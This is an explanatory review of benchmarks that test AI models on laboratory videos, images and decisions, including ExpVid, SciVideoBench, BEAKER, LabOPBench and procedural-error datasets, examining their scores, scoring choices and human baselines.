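The students scored 17.5% on tools and 15.9% on materials, both well below the chance level of 25%. Something must have drawn them towards wrong answers, because bad luck is very unlikely. Someone guessing on 200 questions would score as low as 17.5% only about once in a hundred attempts, and the full set has 1,130 tool questions.

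The most likely cause of the students' low score is the deliberately confusing wrong options, since a person who doesn't know the technical term will tend to pick a more familiar one. A small model, Keye-VL-8B, also scored low on tools, at 16.6%. It is also possible that the students left questions blank and the scorers counted these as wrong.

The students' 37.6% average is the plain mean of the four task scores, while the models' averages give more weight to tasks with more questions. With the models' weighting, the students' average would be about 33%.

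The students did much better on tasks that need little vocabulary. They scored 61.3% on quantities, slightly above GPT-5, and were far ahead on the missing step. "Above human" on *ExpVid* therefore means the models know more laboratory terms and recognise more procedures than students who have never worked in a laboratory. The comparison leaves out level 3 because the students said they couldn't answer those questions without specialised training.

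### Questions about why and what if

Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about 241 JoVE videos in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, aiming for questions that a model could not answer by recognition alone. Each question has ten options, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

The 370 conceptual questions are about the purpose or principle behind what the film shows. The 385 hypothetical questions are about what would happen if something changed or went wrong. One is about what could happen if a 20-minute incubation failed. The right answer is that the compounds being tested would not bind to the enzyme elastase. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered that the enzyme would not start breaking down its target substance, but the researchers add that substance only after the incubation. The 245 quantitative questions require a calculation from numbers in the film, such as the total volume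 of solvent in a mixture (4.462 millilitres).

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions from the video, its transcript and the accompanying paper. Other AI agents tried to answer them, checked that the evidence was visible, and replaced descriptions with timestamps, so a question refers to "the operation shown at" a given time. Human experts then checked and corrected the results. The timestamps make the questions harder to answer from the text alone, but they also direct the model to the relevant moment.

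Two other choices affect what the scores mean. When the narrator mentioned an important number that the film never showed, the experts had it printed onto the frames, so some questions test whether a model can read a caption. The wrong options for quantitative questions came from adding random noise to the right answer, and because this noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, the right answer tends to fall near the middle. Unless later editing removed this pattern, always choosing the fifth-smallest of the ten numbers would be right about a quarter of the time. The models of 2025 do not seem to have used this pattern, since many scored close to 10% on these questions.

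The conclusion of the paper counts 21 models, but the main results table has 35, of which five are proprietary and 30 open, with different sizes of the same model listed separately. These are some of the scores from October 2025:

| Model | All questions | Conceptual | Hypothetical | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 50.8 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
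| InternVL3-78B-Instruct (best open model) | 38.8 | 57.3 | 39.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 24.9 | 30.3 | 28.1 | 11.8 |
| Graduate students | 17.4 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 14.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by a wide margin, but part of its lead may come from having drafted the questions. GPT-5 similarly helped with the questions for level 3 of *ExpVid*, and it came first on that level.

The quantitative scores measure calculation as well as visual perception. When Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score on these questions rose from 11.8% to 34.3% with the same film, so much of the original failure must have been in the calculation. Reasoning helps when a model has to combine several numbers, but in the isoprene film it led the model away from what was on screen.

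For the human comparison, three graduate students from each of the four disciplines answered without reference materials. They scored 17.4%, not far above chance. Unlike the undergraduates in *ExpVid*, they had scientific training, but the films cover more than 25 subjects, from dentistry to plasma physics, and a doctoral student in one branch of chemistry may know little about another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead mostly reflects the breadth of its training data. A laboratory that wanted to rely on a model would need to compare it with people who carry out the filmed procedure themselves.

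### One question taken apart

One conceptual question in the set draws on both what the video shows and background knowledge. The video is about a zeolite (a porous mineral) that contains silver and gives off light. The question is why the researchers use the setup shown between 3:12 and 3:17, while the sample cools. The correct answer is that it maintains a standard high humidity. The wrong options include keeping the sample dry, keeping oxygen away and preventing temperature changes.

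| What the model must see | What the model must know |
|---|---|
| The right five seconds of the film | A desiccator is a sealed vessel that usually keeps things dry |
| A closed glass vessel with a salt solution in it | A saturated potassium sulfate solution keeps the air at about 97% to 98% humidity |
| A label on screen that reads "98% relative humidity" | The light from this material depends on how much water it holds, so every batch should start equally damp |

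Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised the desiccator, named the potassium sulfate solution and correctly concluded that the setup controls humidity. It then rejected the right answer because controlled humidity is not necessarily high, and chose the option about keeping the sample dry. It had missed the label and lacked knowledge of what this salt does.

The label alone is enough to rule out a dry sample, and so is a chemist's knowledge of the solution. A correct answer would therefore not show whether a model had read the label or remembered the chemistry. Asking again with the label blurred would distinguish between these.

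Deng and colleagues sorted the errors of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same way. About 71% involved misreading the video, 63% faulty reasoning and 49% missing knowledge. The shares add up to more than 100% because most wrong answers had several causes, so better vision alone would have corrected only some of them.

### Scores from 2026

The newest figures for both benchmarks come from *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), an audit of 115 video benchmarks. *Video-Index* tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on a sample of up to 300 multiple-choice questions from each benchmark, using 32 frames per video. The model scored 64.5% on *ExpVid* and 65% on *SciVideoBench*, with a margin of error of about five points.

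It is hard to say how much progress this represents on *ExpVid*. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2025 results work out to 64% on the four-option questions and 56% on all the multiple-choice questions, so the newer model gained either almost nothing or about eight points, depending on which kinds of question were in the sample. The newer model was also given sharper images, up to 768 pixels on the long side compared with 224.

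Scores on *SciVideoBench* rose much more, from 46.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 65% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which received far fewer frames. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 54% without any video, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from knowledge and from clues in the questions.

Small open models remain far behind. In *Video-FLAIR*, Kulkarni and Fazli (August 2026) reported that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.4% on *SciVideoBench*, and 33.1% after they trained it to adapt the amount of reasoning to the question. Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Kulkarni and Fazli measured 23.8% with up to 128 frames and *VideoKR* (2026) gives 23.1% with 16, but Deng and colleagues had measured only 16.4% with 768. A difference of a few points between models tested in different papers therefore means very little.

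OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published scores on *ExpVid* or *SciVideoBench* for their strongest models of late 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that these models would do considerably better than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Song and colleagues collected 840 of the hardest questions from 76 video benchmarks of all kinds and let models use software to search the videos, extract frames and enlarge details. GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 71.5% and human volunteers 55%. On matched questions, the tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by about 20 points. The published results on *ExpVid* and *SciVideoBench* come from models that received a fixed set of frames and could not extract more or enlarge details, so they probably understate how much information the best current models can extract from a JoVE film.

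## Does following a procedure mean knowing where to act and what to decide?

A model may recognise that someone is about to drain a flask but fail to identify which part to turn, or to judge whether draining it now would ruin the experiment. *BEAKER* (November 2026) includes questions about where to act, which use still images. *LabOPBench* (October 2026) consists of questions about what to decide, which come with photographs, instrument readings and laboratory records rather than video.

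Models do very poorly at pointing to the right part, which chemists find easy. The best models score close to PhD participants on decisions, but those participants earned less than half of the available marks.

### What *BEAKER* contains

Lin and colleagues had in mind self-driving chemical laboratories, where machines run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones. Ten pairs, each a chemist and a robotics specialist, wrote 1,500 questions. Other pairs then tried each question without seeing the reference answer. This review removed a third of the questions, including some that could be answered by glancing at the colours and some that required more than graduate-level chemistry.

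The remaining 1,000 questions fall into 11 tasks. The table compares the average of the 28 models with Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall score, and with three chemists who did not help build the benchmark. The weight is each task's share of the overall score.

| Task | Questions | Weight | Average model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Chemists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the part to operate (image) | 150 | 12.5% | 9.7 | 34.5 | 88.0 |
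| Draw a path (image) | 150 | 12.5% | 34.7 | 48.9 | 91.0 |
| Identify equipment and reagents (image) | 60 | 5% | 40.0 | 45.0 | 96.7 |
| Judge safety and good practice (image) | 60 | 5% | 41.1 | 55.0 | 95.0 |
| Recognise the state of an experiment (image) | 60 | 5% | 43.9 | 61.7 | 93.3 |
| Understand how apparatus is set up (image) | 60 | 5% | 42.9 | 65.0 | 93.3 |
| Understand an operation (image) | 60 | 5% | 57.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 |
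| Understand an operation (short video) | 125 | 12.5% | 65.7 | 80.8 | 94.4 |
| Follow the steps (mid-length video) | 75 | 12.5% | 56.5 | 64.0 | 92.0 |
| Put events in order (all video lengths) | 150 | 12.5% | 54.3 | 67.2 | 95.0 |
| Fill in blanks about a procedure (long video) | 50 | 12.5% | 53.3 | 62.2 | 96.0 |

Models did best on questions about operations in four-second clips, where guessing would give 25%. They did worse on questions about order, where the average model scored 68.8% for the shortest clips and 57.0% for nine-minute films, but only 37.1% for clips of about 50 seconds. Tests with written captions suggest that the difficulty is in seeing where one step ends and the next begins.

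Not all models have that weakness. On the 50 ordering questions about mid-length clips, Grok 4.20 scored 84% with reasoning on and 48% with it off, so reasoning seems to have helped it a great deal. GPT-5.5, another leading model, scored 32% on the same questions, little better than guessing.

Claude Opus 4.7 led with 59.2 overall, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 57.2, but their 95% intervals overlap. The chemists averaged 93.3, 34 points above Opus 4.7. That gap is much more informative about laboratory skill than a model outscoring the untrained undergraduates in *ExpVid*.

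Lin and colleagues did not test these models' successors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so the scores describe the models of early and mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra's weak result on pipette outlines in *LabWorld* suggests that fine localisation was still difficult for newer models in the autumn.

### Marking the part to operate

Robotics researchers call this task affordance grounding, which *AffordJEV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as finding the visible part of an object that performs a requested operation. To let liquid out of a burette, for example, a person turns the small tap near the bottom. A model that chose a point in the middle of the glass tube would have found the right object, but a robot couldn't release the liquid by acting there.

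Lin and colleagues give the model a photograph, its width and height in pixels, and a question. The model must answer with a single point. Many of the targets are small, such as the tip of a tap or the nozzle of a pipette.

Disagreement about the right spot explains very little of the low scores. Two groups of experts independently marked 300 candidate questions. The final benchmark contains 150 of them, and on all 150, each group's point fell inside the other group's box. The three chemists scored 88.0.

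The scoring is strict, however, because only a point at the exact centre of the target box earns full marks. A point at the middle of an edge earns 33, and one at a corner earns 14. A model that chose random points inside the box would average only about 41, although many of those points might be good enough for grasping a handle. *ChartREG++* (2026), which tests pointing at items in charts, is more lenient and counts any point inside the target as a hit.

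Claude Opus 4.7's score of 34.5 is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have found the centre on about a third of the questions and missed completely on the rest, or it may have usually landed on the right part but off-centre. A robot might cope with the second pattern but not the first. The average model's score of 9.7 is too low for it to have usually landed on the right part.

General skill with laboratory scenes does not guarantee good pointing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores for identifying equipment (66.7%) and for short videos (82.4%), but scored 4.7 for pointing. Robotics training does not guarantee it either, as RoboBrain2.5-8B, a small model for robot manipulation, scored 2.3. But one version of RynnBrain-8B, another small robotics model, scored 28.6, compared with 3.2 for the base version. Specialised training can therefore greatly improve pointing, even if it adds little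 elsewhere. The RynnBrain version that was better at pointing scored only 42.9 overall.

### Drawing a path

In the path task, the model gives a safe route through the picture as a list of four or five points. Experts drew the reference paths, and the score falls as the model's path gets farther from them.

Reversing the scoring formula converts the scores into distances. The chemists' score of 91.0 corresponds to a gap of about 4% of the picture's size, Claude Opus 4.7's 48.9 to about 29%, and the average model's 34.7 to about 42%. In a photograph showing a one-metre width of bench, a horizontal gap of 29% would be about 29 centimetres.

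Lin and colleagues give no chance level for this task. A model that ignores the question and answers with the centre of the picture four times would score at least 37 points, provided the correct path never goes further from the centre than four-tenths of the picture's size. The average model scored only 34.7, so that average is no evidence that models can plan a movement.

### Do models point badly or answer on the wrong scale?

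Some of the low scores may come from a mismatch in how models state positions. Lin and colleagues ask for pixels, but Google trains its models to use a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the picture. Google's *Spatial reasoning* describes this scale for the points its robotics models give, and Google's *image understanding* describes it for the boxes that general Gemini models draw.

Suppose a tap is 1,500 pixels from the left edge of a photograph 2,000 pixels wide. Its position on Google's scale is 750. A scorer who reads that number as pixels would put the point 750 pixels too far to the left, even though the model had found the tap.

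Claude has a related problem with large pictures. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude gives pixel positions for the resized picture, so developers have to convert them or shrink the picture beforehand. Lin and colleagues sent images at their original resolution and describe no conversion. The prompt did ask for pixels within the stated width and height, and the models may have complied. Without the raw answers, nobody can tell how many points were on the wrong scale.

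*Think Before You Locate* (2026), a study of locating structures in medical images, suggests how large the effect can be. It scored the same answers twice, reading the coordinates first as pixels and then on the 0-to-1,000 scale. Average overlap rose from 1.0% to 13.1% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 2.6% to 13.3% for the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Models trained for the task reached more than 70%. Using the wrong scale can therefore hide most of the overlap a model achieves, but these models still did poorly when scored on the right one.

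Evidence also suggests that models can often pick out the right object but not state its position. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tested models on pictures that each contained many similar objects. Models chose the right one of four marked boxes 52.9% to 59.3% of the time, but gave correct coordinates only 8.3% to 25.1% of the time. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time with the boxes and about 9% with coordinates, which explains only part of the gap.

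This suggests a workaround for a laboratory robot, in which other software marks the possible parts and the model chooses among them. Li and colleagues take a similar approach, checking candidate regions in turn from the whole object down to its smallest parts. But the workaround fails if the software doesn't mark the right part, and small transparent taps are easy to miss.

The difficulty also arises outside laboratories. *Zero-shot 2D Grounding with Novel Affordance Types* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 could not reliably locate the usable parts of objects in general pictures. The models tested in *BEAKER* were most likely weak at pointing, but a score as low as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.7 probably exaggerates the weakness. Asking each model for positions in its own usual format, as *ChartREG++* already does for open models, would settle much of the question.

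### What the overall score hides

Experts chose the weights in the overall score to reflect how important each ability is for running experiments. Acting (pointing and paths) counts for 25%, knowledge for 15%, understanding operations and steps for 35%, and reasoning about order and procedure for 25%. Six of the eleven tasks count for 12.5% each, and the other five for 5% each.

A model that failed every pointing question could still score 87.5 overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro came third with 55.5 despite scoring 4.7 for pointing. Such an average makes sense for comparing models, but a robot that needs a tap has to find it, however well it can name flasks.

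The ranking does not depend much on the weights. Lin and colleagues tried four other ways of combining the scores, and the same five models came out on top each time. The overall score combines percentages of correct answers with overlaps between boxes and a formula for distances between paths, so Claude Opus 4.7's 59.2 does not mean that it answered 59.2% of the questions correctly.

For the same reason, the average model's scores of 65.7 on short videos and 9.7 on pointing are not directly comparable. Guessing earns 25% on the first task and close to nothing on the second. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap between guessing and the chemists' score the average model closes. It closes about 59% on short videos and about 11% on pointing, if guessing at pointing earns zero. The difference between following an operation and showing where to perform it remains large, though the problem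 with scales may account for part of it.

### Judging what the evidence means

*LabOPBench* tests a different ability with 756 open-ended questions, 664 on making organic compounds and 92 on materials science. A typical question gives some background and one or more images, then asks what went wrong or what to do next. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience wrote the questions from real laboratory material.

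One case concerns thin-layer chromatography, a quick way to see which substances a sample contains. A chemist puts small spots of the sample near the bottom of a coated plate and stands the plate in a little solvent. The solvent climbs the plate and carries different substances different distances. How far they travel depends on the solvent's polarity, roughly how strongly it attracts molecules whose electric charge is unevenly spread.

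In this case, the chemist had applied the spots correctly, and the pattern on the plate showed that the solvent's polarity was unsuitable. The model wrongly described the spots as badly applied and attributed the pattern to too much sample. Anyone who followed that diagnosis would have run a second plate with less sample and the same solvent.

The rubric for each question has four levels. The first two columns below give the general rule, and the third shows how it might apply to the plate. These sample answers do not come from the benchmark.

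| Score | General rule | Possible answer about the plate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct judgement, with the explanation and action that the question requires | The spots are fine, but the solvent's polarity is wrong; adjust the solvent mixture and run a new plate |
| 2 | Correct judgement, but an important part is missing | The solvent is unsuitable |
| 1 | Some relevant observations or a reasonable suggestion, but no correct judgement | The substances have not separated well; repeat the test |
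| 0 | Wrong judgement, or advice that is unsafe, irrelevant or contradicts the evidence | The plate looks normal; carry on |

The scoring instructions allow half points, but they give at most 1 point to an answer that diagnoses a different problem from the one in the rubric. They list excess sample and unsuitable polarity as different problems, so the model's answer about the plate could earn at most 1 point, however sensible its advice sounded.

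Models were told to name one main cause and one solution for each part of a question, and the scorers ignored later alternatives. This stops a model from earning marks by listing many possible causes. It also denies credit for a correct second possibility, although a careful colleague at the bench might mention two causes and suggest a quick check to tell them apart.

### Scores between a third and a half

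Eight models answered all the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41.9%. Intern-S1-Pro, an open model for science, came last with 28.8%. Scores are percentages of the maximum, so 45.8% is an average of about 1.4 points out of 3. That average is closer to the score for an answer with relevant observations but no correct judgement than to the score for an answer with a correct but incomplete judgement.

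More than half of the questions (425) concern the work after a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, and 201 of these are about thin-layer chromatography. Post-reaction work was also the hardest category for seven of the eight models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.3% on it but 65.0% on the 30 questions about monitoring a reaction. The overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions, so a laboratory with a different mix of problems might see quite different results.

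GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, including their own, without seeing the images. They don't appear to have favoured themselves, since Claude Opus 4.7 came first and, on a subset of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave its own answers lower marks than Gemini gave them. Two human experts also marked about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. On 98% of these, the experts' average mark was within half a point of the models' average. The models agreed with the experts' average more closely than the two experts agreed with each other. This makes the marking fairly trustworthy, at least for Claude's answers, the only ones checked in this way.

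### Nearly as good as a PhD?

Five undergraduates and five PhD participants, all with relevant laboratory experience, answered the same subset of 100 questions on organic chemistry.

| Who answered | Average score | Range of individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 31.0% | 27.4–34.4% |
| PhD participants | 45.9% | 40.8–48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | – |

Seven of the eight models beat the undergraduates' average, but none reached the PhD average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 2.2 points behind the PhD average and scored higher than one of the five PhD participants. With so few participants, a gap of that size does not show that PhD chemists are better at these questions than the model.

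A model's score on *LabOPBench* also does not show that it is ready to replace a PhD chemist. When chemists are unsure, they consult reference works, pick up the flask, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. The participants could do none of these things, so the PhD average of 45.9% probably understates how often PhD chemists make the right decision in their own laboratory. A model could also benefit from reference works and extra measurements, but *LabOPBench* does not test whether it would ask for them when it needs them.

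The human scores also help explain why the two benchmarks give different impressions. Chemists scored 93.3 on *BEAKER*, where most answers are visible in the picture and most questions are multiple choice. The PhD participants scored less than half that on the other benchmark's open questions about uncertain situations. The models are furthest behind people on pointing, which a trained person can do in a moment, and closest to them on judgements that many trained people also get wrong.

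### Seeing the solid and throwing it away

A model can also identify what matters and still choose the wrong action. In another case from *LabOPBench*, a chemist needs to analyse a mixture of solid and liquid by LC-MS, a method that separates the substances in a liquid and measures the masses of their molecules. The expert's answer is to take a sample while stirring, so that it contains a representative share of both, then dissolve it in methanol.

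The model proposed spinning or filtering the mixture and analysing only the clear liquid. It had evidently detected the solid, and removing particles is a sensible habit because they can block the instrument. But the solid was part of what the chemist wanted to measure. If most of the product had come out of the solution as a solid, the analysis would have missed it, and the chemist might have concluded that the reaction had failed.

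With this sample, the model needed to connect what it saw with the purpose of the analysis. A sharper photograph would not have helped it do that, though one might have helped with the misread plate. If an assistant described the scene correctly and then gave this advice, a beginner would find the mistake especially hard to notice, because the correct description would make the advice look trustworthy.

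Models often make errors both in reading the evidence and in deciding what follows from it. Two experts reviewed the 266 answers from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that fell short of full marks on the 100-question subset. Of the error labels they assigned, 40.0% were for misread evidence, 35.8% for conclusions or actions that conflicted with the evidence, and 7.3% for applying general laboratory rules that did not fit the case. These percentages are shares of labels rather than of answers, since one answer could have several labels and the experts found no clearly identifiable error in 107 of the answers.

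A robot can make the correct decision and still fail to carry it out. *Labference* (2026) tests robots on tasks such as bringing a load up to a target weight. If the target is 200 grams and the scale reads 150, for example, the robot should add 50 grams. *Labference* records the choice of weight separately from the movement. Some robot-control models that turn camera images directly into movements picked up the wrong weight and placed it successfully. A system that used a GPT model to direct the robot chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Its long deliberation also made it too slow for practical use.

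## Can models spot a mistake in a recorded procedure?

An assistant that watches someone work has to notice errors that nobody has pointed out. General models did this badly in the published tests, most of which used models from 2024 and 2025. Some missed nearly every mistake, and others gave warnings at almost every step. Models trained on examples of mistakes did much better, but the clearest evidence comes from cooking videos. The one high score from a biology laboratory was reported with too little detail to show how often the model's warnings were right.

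### What a camera can reveal

Procedural errors in a laboratory fall into at least seven kinds. In the examples below, a person washing cells should use a fresh tip to move 200 microlitres from tube A to tube B, mix, and spin the tube for five minutes.

| Error | Example a camera could show | Example that leaves no visible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Nobody mixes tube B | Whoever made the salt solution last week left out an ingredient |
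| Wrong order | Tube B goes into the centrifuge before mixing | Two clear liquids went into the salt solution in the wrong order before filming began |
| Wrong item | The person draws from tube C | Tube A has the right label but holds other cells |
| Wrong amount | The pipette's dial reads 20 | The dial reads 200, but the pipette is out of adjustment |
| Poor technique | The tip is above the liquid and draws in air | The tip fits loosely and leaks slightly |
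| Wrong timing | The centrifuge stops after two minutes | The cells stood in the warm for an hour before filming began |
| Contamination | A used tip goes into tube A | Bacteria were already growing in the salt solution |

No video model can find the errors in the last column, because the recording doesn't show them. Suppose a colleague made the salt solution ten times too strong off camera and labeled the tube with the intended concentration. Everyone who uses it on camera follows the procedure correctly, but the cells die. A model that reports no error has described the recording correctly. Only a measurement, a control sample or the colleague's notes could reveal the mistake.

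The visible errors differ in how much of the recording a model needs to detect them. A wrong dial setting shows in a single frame, if the frame is sharp enough. A used tip can look just like a fresh one, so the model has to keep track of what the tip touched earlier. A skipped step appears in no frame, and the person might still do it later. Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, therefore decide which steps are missing only when the video ends. That is often too late in a laboratory, but many steps have to be done before a particular later step. For example, Tube B needs mixing before the centrifuge starts, so an assistant given this rule could warn the person then.

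Researchers who study everyday tasks sort errors differently. In *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, Loginova and Keller (2026) use five types: a missing step, an extra step, a replaced step, a wrong order, and a step done wrongly. The last type would include wrong amounts, bad timing, poor technique and most contamination, so a model could have a good average score on it and still fail completely on one of them. In a doctoral thesis on the subject, Loginova names inconsistent classifications as one obstacle to progress.

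### Mistakes that only the instructions reveal

Sticking down a cardboard liner with tape doesn't look wrong, but it is a mistake if the instructions call for glue. This example comes from *EgoOops*, a 2025 collection of 50 first-person videos by Haneji, Nishimura and colleagues. Four graduate students followed written instructions for five tasks, two of which (mixing fluorescent colours and dripping solutions onto metal plates) resemble school chemistry. They made mistakes on purpose in half of the videos and tried to avoid them in the other half, but still made some.

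Haneji and colleagues trained a small program to judge each step and then removed the written instructions. They scored it by average precision, which rises towards 100 as a program finds more of the mistakes and raises fewer false alarms. When given the exact start and end of each step, the program scored 34.7 with the instructions and 4.7 without them. Removing the protocol would also make it harder to detect laboratory errors such as adding ethanol instead of wash buffer.

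A protocol is of little use to a model that can't tell which step the video shows. When the model had to find the steps itself, its score fell from 34.7 to 2.5, even with the protocol. It was often comparing what the person did with the wrong line of the protocol.

*EgoOops* leaves out skipped and reordered steps, so its results apply only to steps that people carried out wrongly. It also suggests that laboratory work has its own pattern of errors. Five of the 11 accidents in the collection happened in the metal-plate experiments, where people had to handle small pieces with tweezers and drip liquid into a narrow space.

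Comparing every action with the text also has a drawback, because some departures are harmless. If a protocol says to turn a tube over five times, a sixth turn does no damage. Feldman and colleagues distinguish modifications, such as stirring with a knife when the recipe calls for a spoon, from slips, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl. Slips defeat the purpose of the step and need repair. An assistant that treated both alike would annoy its users by flagging harmless changes, even though it would be right that they depart from the text.

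### Where footage of mistakes comes from

JoVE films contain few mistakes because viewers are meant to copy the procedures, so researchers who need footage of errors have to get it another way.

Staging mistakes is the most common way to get them on video, and it gives exact labels. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mistake Attribution* that staging also introduces a visual bias that makes the footage less realistic. For example, an actor may hold the wrong bottle slightly too long, and a model could learn to recognise the acting instead of the mistake.

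**Editing** creates mistakes from correct footage. The simplest edit is to cut out a step, as Xu and colleagues did for their missing-step questions. Li, Jain and colleagues change the text instead of the video. For example, they pair a clip of someone picking up a pan with the instruction "pick up the sieve", which turns a correct action into a mistake. This produced more than 250,000 examples from one existing collection. The same method could produce thousands of wrong-reagent errors from ordinary laboratory footage. It can't produce examples of poor technique, because the people in the clips work competently, and it doesn't show the consequences of a mistake.

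Loginova and Keller go further and replace part of the video with a generated clip, such as one of milk spilling while someone makes a latte. They use language models to plan the mistake and adjust later steps to fit. They added 102 mistakes to 50 recordings of everyday tasks, and 27 scenes of the person correcting a mistake. The method may work less well for laboratory procedures. *LabInstruct* found that eight leading video generators often left out, reordered or obscured the actions these procedures require, so a generator prompted to show one error might add another that nobody has labelled.

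Loginova and Keller also had five people rate these edited mistakes and a sample of 25 videos from each of four existing collections. The raters decided whether each labelled mistake would have mattered if nobody had corrected it, and scored two other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Collection | Mistakes that would matter | Hard to notice (1–5) | Looks natural on video (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPER (cooking) | 51% | 1.88 | 3.22 |
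| Assembly101 (toy assembly) | 65% | 2.09 | 4.05 |
| *EgoOops* (crafts and experiments) | 72% | 1.63 | 4.31 |
| CaptainCook4D (cooking) | 74% | 2.32 | 3.42 |
| Edited by Loginova and Keller | 89% | 1.76 | 3.54 |

Raters judged between a quarter and a half of the labelled mistakes in the existing collections to be harmless variations. A model that ignored these would lose marks even though the raters agreed with it. The raters also found the mistakes easy to notice, including the edited ones, but they may have overestimated how easy because someone had already marked each mistake for them.

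Simulation can produce a thousand perfectly labelled repeats of the same spill. It works better for robot failures, the subject of *LabRobFail*, than for human mistakes, because people's hand movements and habits are hard to imitate.

**Recording real work** gives the most realistic errors but very few of them. If 2% of steps go wrong, collecting 100 errors takes 5,000 steps. At *FineBio*'s average of 14.3 seconds per step, that is about 20 hours of continuous handling. Experts would have to check all of it and would still miss errors that leave no trace. Filming beginners yields more errors, because people make fewer mistakes as they gain experience. *IndEgo* (2025) combines approaches, with both planned and unplanned mistakes in its 1,166 recordings of industrial tasks.

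A sensible benchmark would probably use staged or edited errors for training and keep real ones for the final test. A model that had learned to spot acting instead of real mistakes would then do poorly on that test.

### LabSuperVision

LabSuperVision, the LabOS project's benchmark, is the main test of error detection in real biology laboratories. Seven researchers recorded work at the bench, in a tissue culture room and at shared instruments. Five experts then marked the steps and labelled errors by type, such as a breach of sterile technique or a wrong duration.

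Cong and colleagues report more than 200 sessions, but the figure in the introduction to a later version of their paper is more than 240. The difference may be whether photographs are counted, since the data card for the public release, *LSV*, lists 251 entries, made up of 217 videos and 34 photographs. Only 90 entries come from smart glasses. The other 161 show the work from a third-person view, and some experiments appear in both sets.

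The card's examples of deliberate errors are skipping a pipetting step, keeping the same tip between reagents, adding reagents in the wrong order, leaving out an incubation or mixing step, and forgetting a critical reagent. Three of these five are omissions, and none involves a wrong amount.

Cong and colleagues tested four models in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. One task was to write out the protocol from the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 2.86 out of 5, and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason-1 scored 2.24. The other task was to identify errors and departures from the protocol, and the leading models scored only about 2.

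Judges scored each answer on how well it matched the experts' notes as a whole, so a score of 2 out of 5 does not mean that a model found 40% of the errors. A model that found one error of two might get the same score as one that found both and invented several more, although the second would be much more frustrating to use in the lab. The scores do show that models were better at describing a procedure than at criticising it.

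### What does "over 90%" count?

Cong and colleagues then trained their own model, LabOS-VLM, on *FineBio*, JoVE films and LabSuperVision. They report that its largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy, and that it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on every measure.

The figure could be overall accuracy or an error-detection rate, the term used in one of the paper's captions. Accuracy normally counts correct steps as well as errors, so if fewer than one item in ten contained an error, a model that never reported any would also exceed 90%. An error-detection rate would normally mean the share of real errors found, and a model that reported an error in every item would score 100% on that. Cong and colleagues give neither the number of test items nor the number of false alarms, so a laboratory can't use the figure to judge how far to trust a warning.

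The test set was probably small. The team used 80% of the pooled recordings for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. A tenth of LabSuperVision's 217 videos is about 22. If the test counted whole videos and the model got 20 of 22 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 72% to 97%. Counting each error separately would give a larger sample, but several errors by one person in one video are not independent evidence.

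How the recordings were divided between training and testing matters even more. Cong and colleagues do not report keeping all recordings of the same person, procedure or experiment in the same set. The release has 251 entries but at most 39 different protocols, an average of at least six entries per protocol. If the split was random, nearly every test recording would have another recording of the same procedure in the training set, and sometimes the same experiment filmed by the other camera. Haneji and colleagues, by contrast, tested their program only on people who did not appear in its training data.

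The public release has no separate test set, so other researchers can't rerun the test on the same recordings. The 90% result is good evidence that training on a laboratory's own recordings helps with more recordings from that laboratory, but weak evidence that it helps with recordings from other laboratories. It can't be compared with the scores of about 2 out of 5 because those use a different scale.

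### Missing everything or flagging everything

*EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how general models go wrong. This multiple-choice test, published in August, has 1,857 clips of cooking, crafts, toy assembly and putting up tents, some of them from *EgoOops*. For each clip, the model receives the whole procedure, the name of the current step and definitions of eight types of error. It answers "correct" or picks one of the types. This is easier than watching someone work, because the model does not have to find the step.

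The table compares three of the models, all from 2024 or 2025, with people who judged a sample of 100 clips. Precision is the share of alarms in which the error type was correct. Recall is low when a model accepts many mistakes as correct.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Correct steps accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoGPT | 66.4% | 94.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 75.0% | 17.5% | 25.6% |
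| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.1% | 5.8% | 10.6% | 97.4% |
| People | 85.9% | – | 82.6% | 65.5% |

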